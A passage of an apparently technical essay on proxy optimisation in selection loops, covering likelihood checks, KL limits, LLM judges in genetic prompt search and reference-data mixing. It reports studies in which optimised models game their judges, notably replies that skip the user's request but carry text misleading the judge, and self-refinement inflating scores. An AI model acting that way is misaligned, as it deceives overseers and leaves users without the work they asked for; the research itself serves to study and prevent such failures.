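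Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tail of the reward scores separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. However, their scores run from 0 to 1, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. Kwa and colleagues use the term for almost the opposite case, in which a few errors are enormous, so these results don't show whether reward models have heavy tails in that sense. They do show that the upper end of the score distribution can differ greatly between prompts, so one measurement pooled across prompts may describe few of them well. Their estimator, which compares the highest values in a sample with one another, can also be very noisy with fewer than 50 responses.

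### Tails on outputs that a loop constructs

Forecasts of rare behaviour can work well when future inputs resemble the sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a test with 7,725 queries (25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals). Risk estimates from 30% of the queries reliably predicted the worst cases among the other 70%, with both groups drawn from the same pool. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from an evaluation set to far larger deployments and also depends on past queries being representative of future ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) concludes from such work that a measured rate should be interpreted relative to the inputs used to measure it.

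When a loop prompts a fixed model with the parent program, every generation supplies inputs that were not in the original pool. Measuring the tail of the error distribution on base samples therefore cannot establish how often large errors occur among revisions of a program selected in a late generation.

The measurement can overstate or understate the risk. A base model may have a heavy-tailed error that the loop never reaches, because no series of small gains leads to it. In the quadratic example, the error has a light tail on base outputs, yet the loop still passes the point where quality peaks. Or suppose that errors above 10⁴ occur once in 100 million base outputs, but one late parent is a single edit away from such an error, and the model makes that edit in one revision out of 50. Sixteen revisions of that parent then have a 28% chance of including the error, and best-of-16 will select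 it whenever it appears.

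## Why a likelihood check under the base model is not enough

A developer might try to block such errors with a likelihood check, which rejects any output whose probability under the base model is too low. How well this works depends partly on the threshold. In the last example, the model makes the harmful edit in one out of 50 revisions, so a check that rejects edits rarer than one in 1,000 would let it through.

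### Checking each revision against its parent

The check that needs the least extra compute uses a revision's likelihood given its parent, which the model already computes when it writes the revision. Suppose a loop needs 20 edits in a row to reach some program, the model makes each edit in 20% of its attempts, and the right edit always scores highest. Every edit passes a check that rejects anything below 5%. Without selection, a chain would make all 20 edits about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. With selection, a loop that draws 16 revisions per generation and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 57% chance of making all 20 edits in 20 generations.

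Adding up the negative log-probabilities along the whole line of descent helps. The 20 edits come to 1.6 nats each, or 32 nats in total, so a limit of 10 nats would stop them. But this total measures only how unusual the edits were, and a few fairly ordinary edits can produce a program that the base model would almost never write directly. The three edits behind the parcel lookup table total only 5.1 nats, compared with 13.8 nats for writing such a program from the task alone. A check on drift therefore has to score the finished output given the task.

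### Length and averages

Length and averaging distort this score too, which makes it hard to set a threshold. In the invented example below, the altered program has ten tokens that each have a log-probability of −7, or a probability of about 1 in 1,100.

| Program | Tokens | Total log-probability, in nats | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | −250 | −0.25 |
| Altered | 1,000 | −317.5 | −0.32 |
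| Ordinary but longer | 1,300 | −325 | −0.25 |

A threshold of −320 on the total log-likelihood rejects the longer program, which has nothing wrong with it, and accepts the altered one. A threshold on the average does little better. If the averages of fresh programs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold strict enough to reject the altered program would also reject about 9% of ordinary ones.

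Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that average log-probability can hide an error almost completely. They study models that have to copy a string of zeros and ones. If a model from a wide class of common designs confidently copies one endless string at every length, then for long enough inputs there is another string that it copies wrongly. The correct copy of that second string still gets an average log-probability almost as good as the first string's. For example, if a model gives 999 tokens a probability of 0.999 and the last one 0.001, the average is −0.008 nats per token, which looks like near certainty.

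A check could count improbable tokens instead of averaging over all tokens. If ordinary programs of 1,000 tokens contain an average of two tokens as rare as those in the altered program, and these occur independently, fewer than one in 20,000 ordinary programs will contain ten or more, so the altered program would stand out.

But the tokens that change what an output does may not be rare under the base model. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a base model with versions that reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics. In one version, the next-token probabilities barely changed at 98% of positions. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens in the base model's answers, about 38 per answer, with that version's choices raised accuracy on a competition from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. Where the two models clearly differed, the trained model's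 top choice was among the base model's top three over 90% of the time.

Those changes improved the answers, but a harmful change could be just as small. Suppose 38 tokens in a 1,000-token output each have a probability of 0.2 in places where the usual choice has 0.7. The average log-probability per token falls by only 0.05 nats, and no single token looks strange.

### Probable outputs that are not typical

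A high likelihood doesn't show that an output is ordinary. Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable result of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but its probability is only about 10⁻⁴⁶, so in practice nobody would see it. A typical run contains about 100 tails. Each run with exactly 100 tails is far less probable than 1,000 heads, but there are about 10¹⁴⁰ of them. The sequences whose average log-probability is close to the expected value form the typical set, which contains nearly everything that sampling produces. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that this set often excludes the most likely sequence.

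Research on image models made the problem well known. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on photographs of things such as trucks and horses, then had it score photographs of house numbers. It gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than new images of the kind it had trained on, needing 2.39 bits per colour value instead of 3.46 (fewer bits mean a higher likelihood). A model trained on house numbers didn't give the other photographs a higher likelihood. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the pattern as strongest when the unfamiliar data is simpler than the training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggested typical sets as the explanation in a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). One model of clothing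 pictures gave its highest likelihood to an all-black image, which it was never seen to generate.

In language models, the closest equivalent is repetitive text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored several continuations with a 13-billion-parameter model. A repetitive one was among the most probable per token, while the least probable was well-formed but used the word "carrot" in an unusual way. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), repetition became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved, then returned in models trained to reason at length.

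Unfamiliar text can also score well without being repetitive. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) treated newsgroup posts as familiar text and tested whether likelihood could pick out sentences from film reviews. They report AUROC, the chance that a check ranks a random unfamiliar text as more suspicious than a random familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Likelihood from a Llama 2 model scored 0.008, so it ranked about 99% of pairs the wrong way round. They attribute this to the film-review sentences being much shorter.

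Averaging over tokens should remove most of that effect, but the results are still uneven. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested perplexity, which is based on this average, on a small model trained on a broad collection of text. The AUROC was 0.99 for posts from Twitter, 0.65 for posts from 4chan and 0.48, no better than guessing, for a set of reports.

A check can also reject outputs that are too probable. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed comparing the average log-probability of a batch with its expected value and flagging large differences in either direction. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, this test would catch 1,000 heads in a row but miss 900 heads followed by 100 tails, which has exactly the expected average even though the order is clearly not random. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss data from another source if that source's typical set lies inside the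 model's typical set.

### Rejecting the best discoveries

A stricter threshold rejects more strange outputs, but it also rejects the discoveries that justify running a loop. On the Heilbronn problem, sampling would have needed hundreds of millions of programs to match evolution. A check that rejected every kind of program rarer than one in a million would therefore have rejected the best results, even though the audit found no exploits among them.

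If a check passes only kinds of output that the base model writes at least once in 10,000 tries, then 30,000 fresh samples from that model would include any given kind about 95% of the time. Repeated selection could still save compute, but it couldn't produce any kind of output that ordinary sampling couldn't.

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) used five open language models to measure the perplexity of abstracts from more than two million papers published after the models' training data ended. Award-winning conference papers and papers on year-end lists of breakthroughs had higher perplexity than average. But the papers with the highest perplexity were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. The correlation between perplexity and average review ratings was positive but very weak,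 as low as 0.03. In the humanities, the work with the lowest perplexity was the most celebrated.

A threshold on perplexity would therefore remove some of the best science along with some of the worst. Scientists and reviewers had already filtered these papers. A loop's improbable outputs have passed only the loop's proxy, so the share of good work among those outputs could be much lower.

The problem also affects ordinary writing. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) argues that almost all long, grammatically correct strings have an abnormally low probability under any given language model. Low probability alone is therefore weak evidence of a fault. The result doesn't mean that most of what people write would fail a check, because it counts every string equally.

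### When the base model imitates trusted people

Distance from the base model is also an imperfect measure of distance from the people whose behaviour the model learned to predict. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that maximises a flawed reward while a KL limit keeps it close to a predictive model of trusted people. The limit is supposed to stop the agent from doing anything those people wouldn't do.

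Training makes the predictor give enough probability to what people do, but the predictor can still give probability to things people never do. Suppose people never take some action, but the predictor gives it a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that matches the predictor exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the predictor but an infinite KL divergence from human behavior.

Cohen and colleagues show that this gap matters most in unprecedented situations. Their argument uses an idealised predictor that assigns an initial weight to every computable hypothesis about how people act, and halves that weight for each extra bit of code needed to describe the hypothesis.

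1. Take any hypothesis that has predicted people well so far. Add a clause to it, so that people behave as before until some new event happens and then do whatever maximises the reward.
2. If the clause takes Δ bits of code, the new hypothesis starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the old one.
3. The event has never happened, so both hypotheses have made identical predictions, and no amount of past data can change their relative weight.
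4. When the event happens, the predictor must therefore give a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to people switching to the reward-maximising behaviour. An agent that makes the switch with certainty pays at most Δ bits of KL divergence, or about 0.69Δ nats.

If the clause took 20 bits, the penalty for the switch would be at most 13.9 nats. A more realistic 100 bytes of code would raise that limit to 555 nats, which is loose for a single short answer. But the penalty applies only once, so over a million tokens it averages at most 0.0006 nats per token. More training data helps very little, because the event only has to be new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows extremely slowly.

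Simple behaviour is the main concern because it takes little code to describe. Complicated misbehaviour takes more code, so a KL limit restrains it better. Cohen and colleagues also show that KL is not an especially bad choice of limit. Under a limit on total variation distance, which compares probabilities by subtracting them, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the predictor imitates people perfectly.

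In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, an agent based on the language model Mixtral played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the full reward. When the agent's total KL divergence from the base model was limited to 20 nats per 256-token transcript, it learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. The first few silences used up most of this limit. After that, more silence was likely under the base model and added almost nothing to the KL divergence. In longer chats with the same total limit, the KL divergence per token was lower, but the share of silent turns stayed the same or rose. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit total KL divergence instead of the amount per token.

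With a budget of 10 nats, the agent also moved towards silence, though less completely. Cohen and colleagues note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000 and think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would go like this. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from people's than from the base model's. But they didn't measure how often such conversations occur, and the theorem assumes an ideal predictor, which no real language model is. The experiment shows that a simple behaviour can be reached with a small KL divergence from the base model, but not that high-reward behaviour is usually simple.

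The same weakness could affect a likelihood check in a selection loop. By the hundredth generation, the parent may be unlike any program a person has asked for help with, so the base model's probabilities for its revisions are based on little relevant training data. Scoring the revised program given only the task keeps the parent out of the prompt, but if the program opens strangely, the model can still assign high probability to a strange and simple continuation.

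Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If one of those hypotheses is correct, a system that stays close to this predictor stays at least as close to the trusted people's behaviour. They had no practical way to build the predictor, and it could also limit useful behaviour that people have never shown.

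### Comparing two models

A likelihood check works much better with a second model for comparison. Zhang and colleagues divide a text's probability under a general pretrained model by its probability under a copy fine-tuned on familiar text. The ratio is high when fine-tuning made the text only slightly more likely, or less likely. Length and simple wording affect both probabilities, so much of their effect cancels.

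Suppose a short, unfamiliar sentence has a log-probability of −40 under the general model and −44 under the fine-tuned copy, while a long, familiar post has −540 and −450. The post looks far stranger than the sentence if we use only the fine-tuned copy's likelihood. The log ratio is +4 for the sentence and −90 for the post, so the ratio correctly flags the sentence as unfamiliar. The table gives AUROC results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

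| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood alone | Ratio of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film-review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Five kinds of voice-assistant request | Two other kinds | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests on 150 subjects | Requests on other subjects | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

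The ratio did worse than plain likelihood on spam text messages. Zhang and colleagues explain that these often contain deliberate misspellings, so a general model of normal language describes them poorly. When they fine-tuned the comparison model on spam, the ratio's AUROC rose to 1.000. The choice of comparison model therefore matters, and the best choice may require examples of the departures that the check is supposed to catch.

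*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found a similar trade-off in detecting AI-written text. A detector that used only likelihood wrongly flagged formal human prose. Adding a model of human writing raised the AUROC against newspaper text from 0.838 to 0.992, but made the detector worse at recognising text from different AI systems.

The courier firm could use programs that engineers have tested on real deliveries as the familiar text. It would fine-tune a copy of the base model on them and compare the two models' probabilities for each new winner, given only the task. Scoring a 1,200-token program with both models requires processing about 2,400 tokens plus the prompts, much less than producing an evolved candidate took in the experiments by Oved and colleagues. Estimating the program's rarity from 100,000 fresh samples of the same length would take 120 million tokens. The firm needs access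 to both models' probabilities and enough tested programs for fine-tuning.

This is a good reason to run the check, but Zhang and colleagues tested it on texts from existing datasets, not on outputs selected by a search. It could be less accurate on programs from late in the search that differ from tested ones in a single important line. If the loop also used the check to choose parents, the check would become part of the proxy, and selection would favour its mistakes too.

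### Distance and the proxy's error

Premise 5 is too strong if it means that likelihood gives no useful warning. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that a model's perplexity for a statement closely followed how often its phrases occurred in the training data, so perplexity measures unfamiliarity. The paper also found that probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, became less accurate as statements became less familiar. A proxy might degrade in the same way, and a developer would then have good reason to inspect improbable winners first.

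Likelihood is a poor measure of whether an output is good. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found no correlation between perplexity and factual accuracy in texts on scientific topics. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), models that had to avoid commas or the word "the" often gave much thinner answers, although they could write full ones in two steps. The base model's perplexity didn't distinguish the thin answers from the full ones. For one model, tested on only 20 pairs, the thin answers had a perplexity of 5.6 and the full ones 5.1.

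Suppose that 100 of a loop's 1,000 late winners have badly inflated scores. A likelihood check flags 90 of them, along with 540 of the 900 sound programs, because real improvements are often unusual too. Only 14% of the flagged programs are bad, so rejecting them all would discard most of the sound ones. Among the 370 programs that pass, 2.7% are bad, compared with 10% of all the winners. That would help engineers decide what to test first, but ten bad programs would still get through. The check would do worse against a flaw like the one in the PRISM evaluator, because the base model may often produce programs that benefit from the flaw, which would make them look ordinary.

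In the noiseless example of extremal Goodhart, reversing the bend in the quality curve changes true quality in generation 10 from 2.0 to 33.4. The base model and the loop's outputs stay the same, so any likelihood check gives the same result in both cases.

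## LLM judges under iterative prompt and output search

A likelihood check can't separate those two cases, so the loop depends on its proxy to do it. A program can check the answer for some tasks, but usually not for essays, summaries or replies to customers, so developers often use an LLM judge for these.

### Genetic prompt search

Many of these loops search for a prompt instead of a finished output. The courier firm, for example, might want the best instructions for a model that answers customers' complaints. A genetic prompt search looks for them by trial and error. It starts with several versions of the instructions, tries each on sample complaints, scores the replies and keeps the prompts that score highest. A language model then writes new prompts by rewriting one of these (mutation) or combining parts of two (crossover). The current set of prompts is called the population, and a prompt's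 score is called its fitness.

EvoPrompt, Promptbreeder and GEPA are well-known examples of iterative prompt search. According to *PromptOps* (2026), EvoPrompt uses two standard evolutionary algorithms and has a language model write the mutations. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes GEPA's cycle.

1. GEPA picks a parent from the prompts that do best on at least some of the tasks.
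2. It runs the parent on a small batch of tasks.
3. A language model reads the full transcripts and the feedback on each task, then writes a revised prompt.
4. GEPA tests the revision on the batch and, if the score improves, on a larger validation set.
5. It adds the revision to the pool. At the end of the search, it returns the prompt with the highest validation score.

*GEPA* (2025), the system's own paper, explains that a prompt's chance of becoming a parent depends on how many tasks it has the top score on, so a prompt that is best for only one type of complaint can still be chosen. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) describes a version with crossover, which merges complementary edits from two parents.

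Drift can be harder to notice here than in program search, because the loop edits the prompt but scores the replies. One sentence added to the prompt can change every reply. The new replies may be very unlikely given the original prompt, even though they are likely given the evolved one.

### When a judge supplies the score

Prompt search doesn't need an LLM judge if a program can check the answers. The GEPA variant in *Beyond the Answer* (2026) uses a proof checker for mathematics and an answer check for science questions, so a wrong answer doesn't score higher for being persuasive.

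Such checks also catch harmful edits that look sensible. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added generic rules to the prompt of a small model that answers questions from documents. The number of cases that passed automated checks on citations and content fell from 26 to 9 out of 30.

An automated score can have flaws of its own. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its code ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the test harness filled in a default of 3 out of 5. This default was closer to the reference ratings on average than the judge's real ratings had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92 and the loop selected the placeholder as the best version.

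With an LLM judge, the wording of an output can also affect its score. Wahi reports that judges give too much weight to surface features of code, such as tidy structure and descriptive comments, and too little to faults that only show when the code runs. A prompt is more likely to survive selection if its outputs contain text that raises the score, whether or not that text makes the work better.

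This matters more as real improvements become harder to find. Suppose each revision changes an output's mark in two independent ways, through the quality of the work and through its appeal to the judge. Changes in appeal have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each point of appeal lowers true quality by 0.2 points, perhaps because the revision adds padding. The loop keeps the revision with the highest mark out of 16.

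| Standard deviation of changes to the work, in points | Rise in the judge's mark per generation | Share of that rise due to appeal | Change in true quality per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 20% | +1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 50% | +0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 96% | −0.14 |

Early in the search, selection mostly improves the quality of the work. Once the work is nearly as good as the model can make it, selection almost entirely favors appeal. Quality then falls while the judge's mark keeps rising. The example assumes that appeal can increase without limit and that the marking scale has no maximum, which makes the decline steadier than it would be in practice.

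### Self-refinement against a judge

Judges' marks diverged from human marks in much older models. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays. One copy of the model marked an essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. The two copies repeated this five times. Each new version replaced the last, so the loop didn't select among rival versions. Three people also marked every version, and nobody saw two versions from the same chain of revisions.

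With GPT-3.5, the judge's marks rose well above the human marks and then levelled off, while the human marks fell in the last round. The judge's and human marks kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human marks levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few.

Pan and colleagues then had the same model mark each essay without the earlier exchange in its context. Its marks stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the shared history and not simply from using an LLM as the judge. The gap between the judge's marks and the human marks appeared when the writer and judge were given the same number of past versions, and it widened when that number rose from one to three. The gap was not statistically significant when they were given different numbers.

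GPT-4's marks were less inflated, and the human marks for its essays rose in the later rounds. Both models are now several generations old, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current models. The remedy is still easy to try, since it only requires a judge that sees nothing but the current output.

### Training against an imitation of a stronger judge

A fresh judge helps much less if it shares a weakness with the judge inside the loop. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found such a weakness using a design like the one behind the overoptimisation curves, where a "gold" model stands in for true quality.

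Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which scored each reply from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others wrote out their reasoning first, and were trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. They then used each small judge as the reward for training three chat models, and had the gold judge score the trained models' replies to 1,000 new requests.

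Most of the chat models trained with judges that gave a score immediately eventually earned the highest possible score from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. With a larger judge, the gold scores peaked later and higher but still fell. Liu, Yu and colleagues also tried four KL penalties with the largest of these judges. The strongest penalty was 100 times the weakest, and the gold scores fell in much the same way each time. This result applies only to the range they tested, because a strong enough penalty would have to keep the model near its starting point.

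With the reasoning judges, by contrast, both the training judge's and the gold judge's scores approached the top of the scale. The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. On these figures alone, reasoning appears to have solved the problem.

The researchers then read about 100 replies from the model they examined most closely, which was trained from Llama-3.1-8B. All of these replies used the same strategy. They didn't do what the user had asked, and they included text that misled the judge into treating this as correct.

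The judges already had instructions to treat text written to win a high mark as very poor. Liu, Yu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several more times to target this particular strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares a model's replies with those of a baseline model. On the benchmark's creative-writing questions, the Llama model beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time.

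| Model | Arena-Hard creative writing | Arena-Hard difficult requests |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that gives marks | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The Llama model trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs reached its scores in a similar way. It nearly matched o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on both sets of questions.

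The strategy worked much less well on difficult requests than on creative writing for the Llama model trained with a judge that gives scores, and models trained from two Qwen starting points did less well on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both date from 2025, so judges from late 2026 might recognise this strategy, though others might still work.

### Agreement before training and behaviour after it

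A developer choosing among these judges would normally compare how well they agree with the gold judge on ordinary replies. In the figures below, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement on ordinary replies | Gold judge's marks during long training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate mark | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, immediate mark, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
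| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement on ordinary replies failed under training, while the one with the lowest did not, at least according to the gold judge's scores. Agreement therefore gave almost no information about whether a judge would fail under optimisation, as one would expect from extremal Goodhart.

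The split most likely arose because the two kinds of judge had different flaws. A judge that copied only the gold judge's scores had errors of its own, and a model that exploited them scored lower with the gold judge. A judge that copied the gold judge's reasoning probably copied its flaws too, so outputs that exploited those flaws scored well with both. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that copying the reasoning was essential for the high scores from the gold judge, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

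The result also weakens the evidence from a common kind of experiment, in which a second model stands in for true quality. A fall in the second model's score is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rise is much weaker evidence of success, because the search may have found outputs that mislead both models.

### What carries over to prompt and program search

Liu, Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters after each batch of scores. A genetic prompt search leaves the parameters alone and selects among whole prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that genetic search would find the same strategy, or how long that would take.

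The judge's flaw carries over to other search methods because it doesn't depend on how the search produced the reply. Any loop that ranks outputs with the same judge, even best-of-n, will tend to keep a reply that the judge scores too highly. Prompt search can also spread such replies quickly, since a prompt that leads the model to write them affects every task at once.

Finding the strategy may be harder without retraining. The slow rise in gold marks suggests that the original Llama model rarely wrote such replies, although the experiment didn't measure how often. After training, all of the 100 or so inspected replies used the strategy, which implies a rate above about 97%. If the original rate was one in 10,000, best-of-n would need about 35,000 draws per reply to match the trained model's rate. A prompt search would need either a single prompt that happened to elicit the strategy or a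 series of small changes that each raised the mark.

Written feedback could shorten the search. Systems such as GEPA show the rewriting model both scores and comments on each task, and a judge's comments indicate what that judge rewards. This helps the loop improve the work if the judge is right, but it could also guide the loop towards outputs that the judge wrongly rewards.

### An evolutionary baseline

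In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) make one of the few direct comparisons between genetic prompt search and reinforcement learning on a flawed score. They built 72 simulated settings in which a model writes a plan for doing well under a set of rules. In 32 of them, the rules come from real regulations with later corrections removed, which reopens loopholes that regulators had closed. Another 20 contain planted loopholes in realistic institutions, and the last 20 move those planted loopholes to invented worlds.

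A language model turns each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their effects from written rules and adds up the score. Persuasive wording can therefore affect the score less than it would with an ordinary LLM judge. Human checkers accepted 89.8% of a sample of the recorded actions as reasonable readings of the plan.

The next table shows the share of known loopholes each method found with the same number of plans. Independent sampling drew all its plans in one pass, while the other two methods built on earlier results.

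| Method | Real regulations | Planted, realistic | Planted, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| EvoPrompt | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

EvoPrompt found clearly more loopholes than independent sampling in only one of the three groups. On real regulations it did no better, which suggests that most of the loopholes it found there were already within the base model's effective support. This counts against premise 3 for genetic prompt search. Reinforcement learning did best on real regulations but worst in the invented worlds, so it isn't always the strongest search either.

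On real regulations, an LLM rated EvoPrompt's plans 1.9 out of 4 for feasibility, compared with 2.8 for both reinforcement learning and a baseline that repeatedly prompted the same model without evolving a population. It also rated them higher for severity, 2.9 against 1.9. Liu, Mou and colleagues attribute this to invented institutional details.

If the ratings are right, evolution moved towards plans that looked powerful but that nobody could carry out. A simulator that turns an impossible plan into a list of permitted actions may score it as though it would work. But the ratings came from an LLM, so they are weaker evidence than the counts of known loopholes, which used a matching method that agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 test pairs.

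### Splitting the task into requirements

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution without an Oracle* that evolution can work well with only an LLM judge. Their system, MADE, splits an instruction into separate requirements, such as that a chart be a scatter plot or have a title. The judge marks whether the output meets each requirement, and the score is the share it meets. The judge's comments then guide the next revision.

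The search kept four candidates at a time and ran for three rounds. On a benchmark of software projects, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% for the best initial candidate to 61.9%, while the best rival system met 39.9%. On the harder half of a test of complicated instructions, the share of outputs that satisfied every constraint rose from 72% for a single attempt to 95%.

Part of the first gain could come from making more attempts. The starting figure is the best of four candidates, and three more rounds bring the total to at most 13. A comparison with the best of 13 independent candidates would show how much evolution added.

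The share of software projects solved completely fell from 3.6% to 1.8%. That would match a drop from two projects to one out of 55, so it may be due to chance. But there is no sign that meeting more requirements led to more completely solved projects.

On two other benchmarks, one for reasoning and similar abilities and one for charts, the reported scores came from the judge itself. The average score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5 on the first and from 46 to 60 out of 100 on the second. These gains show that the loop got better at getting high scores from its judge, which would also happen if it were exploiting the judge's mistakes. When Zhao, Yang and colleagues removed the written comments and passed on only the scores, the chart score fell to 54, so the comments made the search more effective.

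They also tested the judge's consistency. On a measure where 1 means that repeated marks always agree, it scored 0.90 with extra randomness in its answers and 0.93 with noise added to the chart images. They attribute this consistency to marking each requirement separately. This is reasonable, since "does the chart have a title?" leaves less to interpretation than "is this a good chart?", but they didn't compare the judge with one that marked the whole task at once. A consistent judge can also be inaccurate if it makes the same mistake every time.

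*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), which used a Llama 3.3 judge to choose between prompts, also reports a favourable result. The researchers took 10 of the resulting prompts and 10 from a rival method, then had judges from other model families mark the same saved outputs against reference answers. The paper's prompts had led 4.68 to 4.50 under the original judge, and they stayed ahead under every other judge. Their lead is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of Llama 3.3, and the reference answers gave the judges something to check the outputs against. The result is weaker evidence against a flaw that many judges share, like the one exploited in both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

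Explicit requirements don't guarantee that a judge will resist exploitation in longer searches. Liu, Yu and colleagues' rubrics also broke each request into specific points. They raised an untrained judge's agreement with the gold judge from 42 to 61, but the chat models trained against a judge with rubrics learned to exploit it. MADE's requirements may be harder to exploit because many of them concern visible facts about a finished program or chart. But 13 candidates per task is very light selection, and a flaw that took reinforcement learning hundreds of steps to find would probably not appear in three rounds.

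## Keeping the evaluator valid as the loop moves

The argument is strongest when the proxy never changes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) links the familiar rise and fall in quality to optimising against a fixed reward model. A developer can try to keep the loop's outputs close to the base model, where people have checked the proxy, so that premise 3 fails. Alternatively, the developer can let the outputs move and recheck the proxy on what the loop now produces, which keeps premise 2 true.

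### Mixing reference data into every round

A loop that retrains its model can add reference data to the winners in each round. These data can be human work or the base model's own outputs. Ferbach and colleagues study the update

pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − s) · p_ref(x) + s · pₜ(x) · H(x),

where p_ref is the reference distribution and s is the share of the training data that comes from selection. H(x) is the factor, always below K, by which choosing among K candidates changes an output's probability. (They write s as λ/(1 + λ).)

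If no output is more than M times as probable as it is under the reference, then after the next round the ratio is at most (1 − s) + sKM. When s is below 1/K, the ratio never exceeds (1 − s)/(1 − sK), however many rounds the loop runs. The KL divergence never exceeds the logarithm of this limit. With K = 4 and s = 20%, the ratio is at most 4 and the KL divergence at most 1.39 nats. Ten rounds of pure selection with K = 4 would allow a ratio of about a million.

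The same calculation works for best-of-16 if selected outputs make up less than one sixteenth of the data. If they make up 5%, no error can become more than 4.75 times as common as in the reference. Above one sixteenth, the protection is much weaker. If half the data come from best-of-16, an error that starts in one in a million outputs and always ranks first becomes about eight times as common each round, until it appears in about half of the outputs.

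Ferbach and colleagues also prove that reward still rises. The average of e^r exceeds its reference value by at least

s(1 − s)² × (K − 1)/K × Var(e^r)/e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward and the variance is over the reference distribution. With s = 20%, this is about an eighth of the gain that they guarantee for one round of pure selection. The actual price can also be high. If the trait that the proxy rewards follows a bell curve, best-of-16 with a 5% share eventually raises its average by about 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for a single ordinary round. The limit also holds back good outputs, so a program that the base model writes once in a billion tries would still appear less than five times in a billion.

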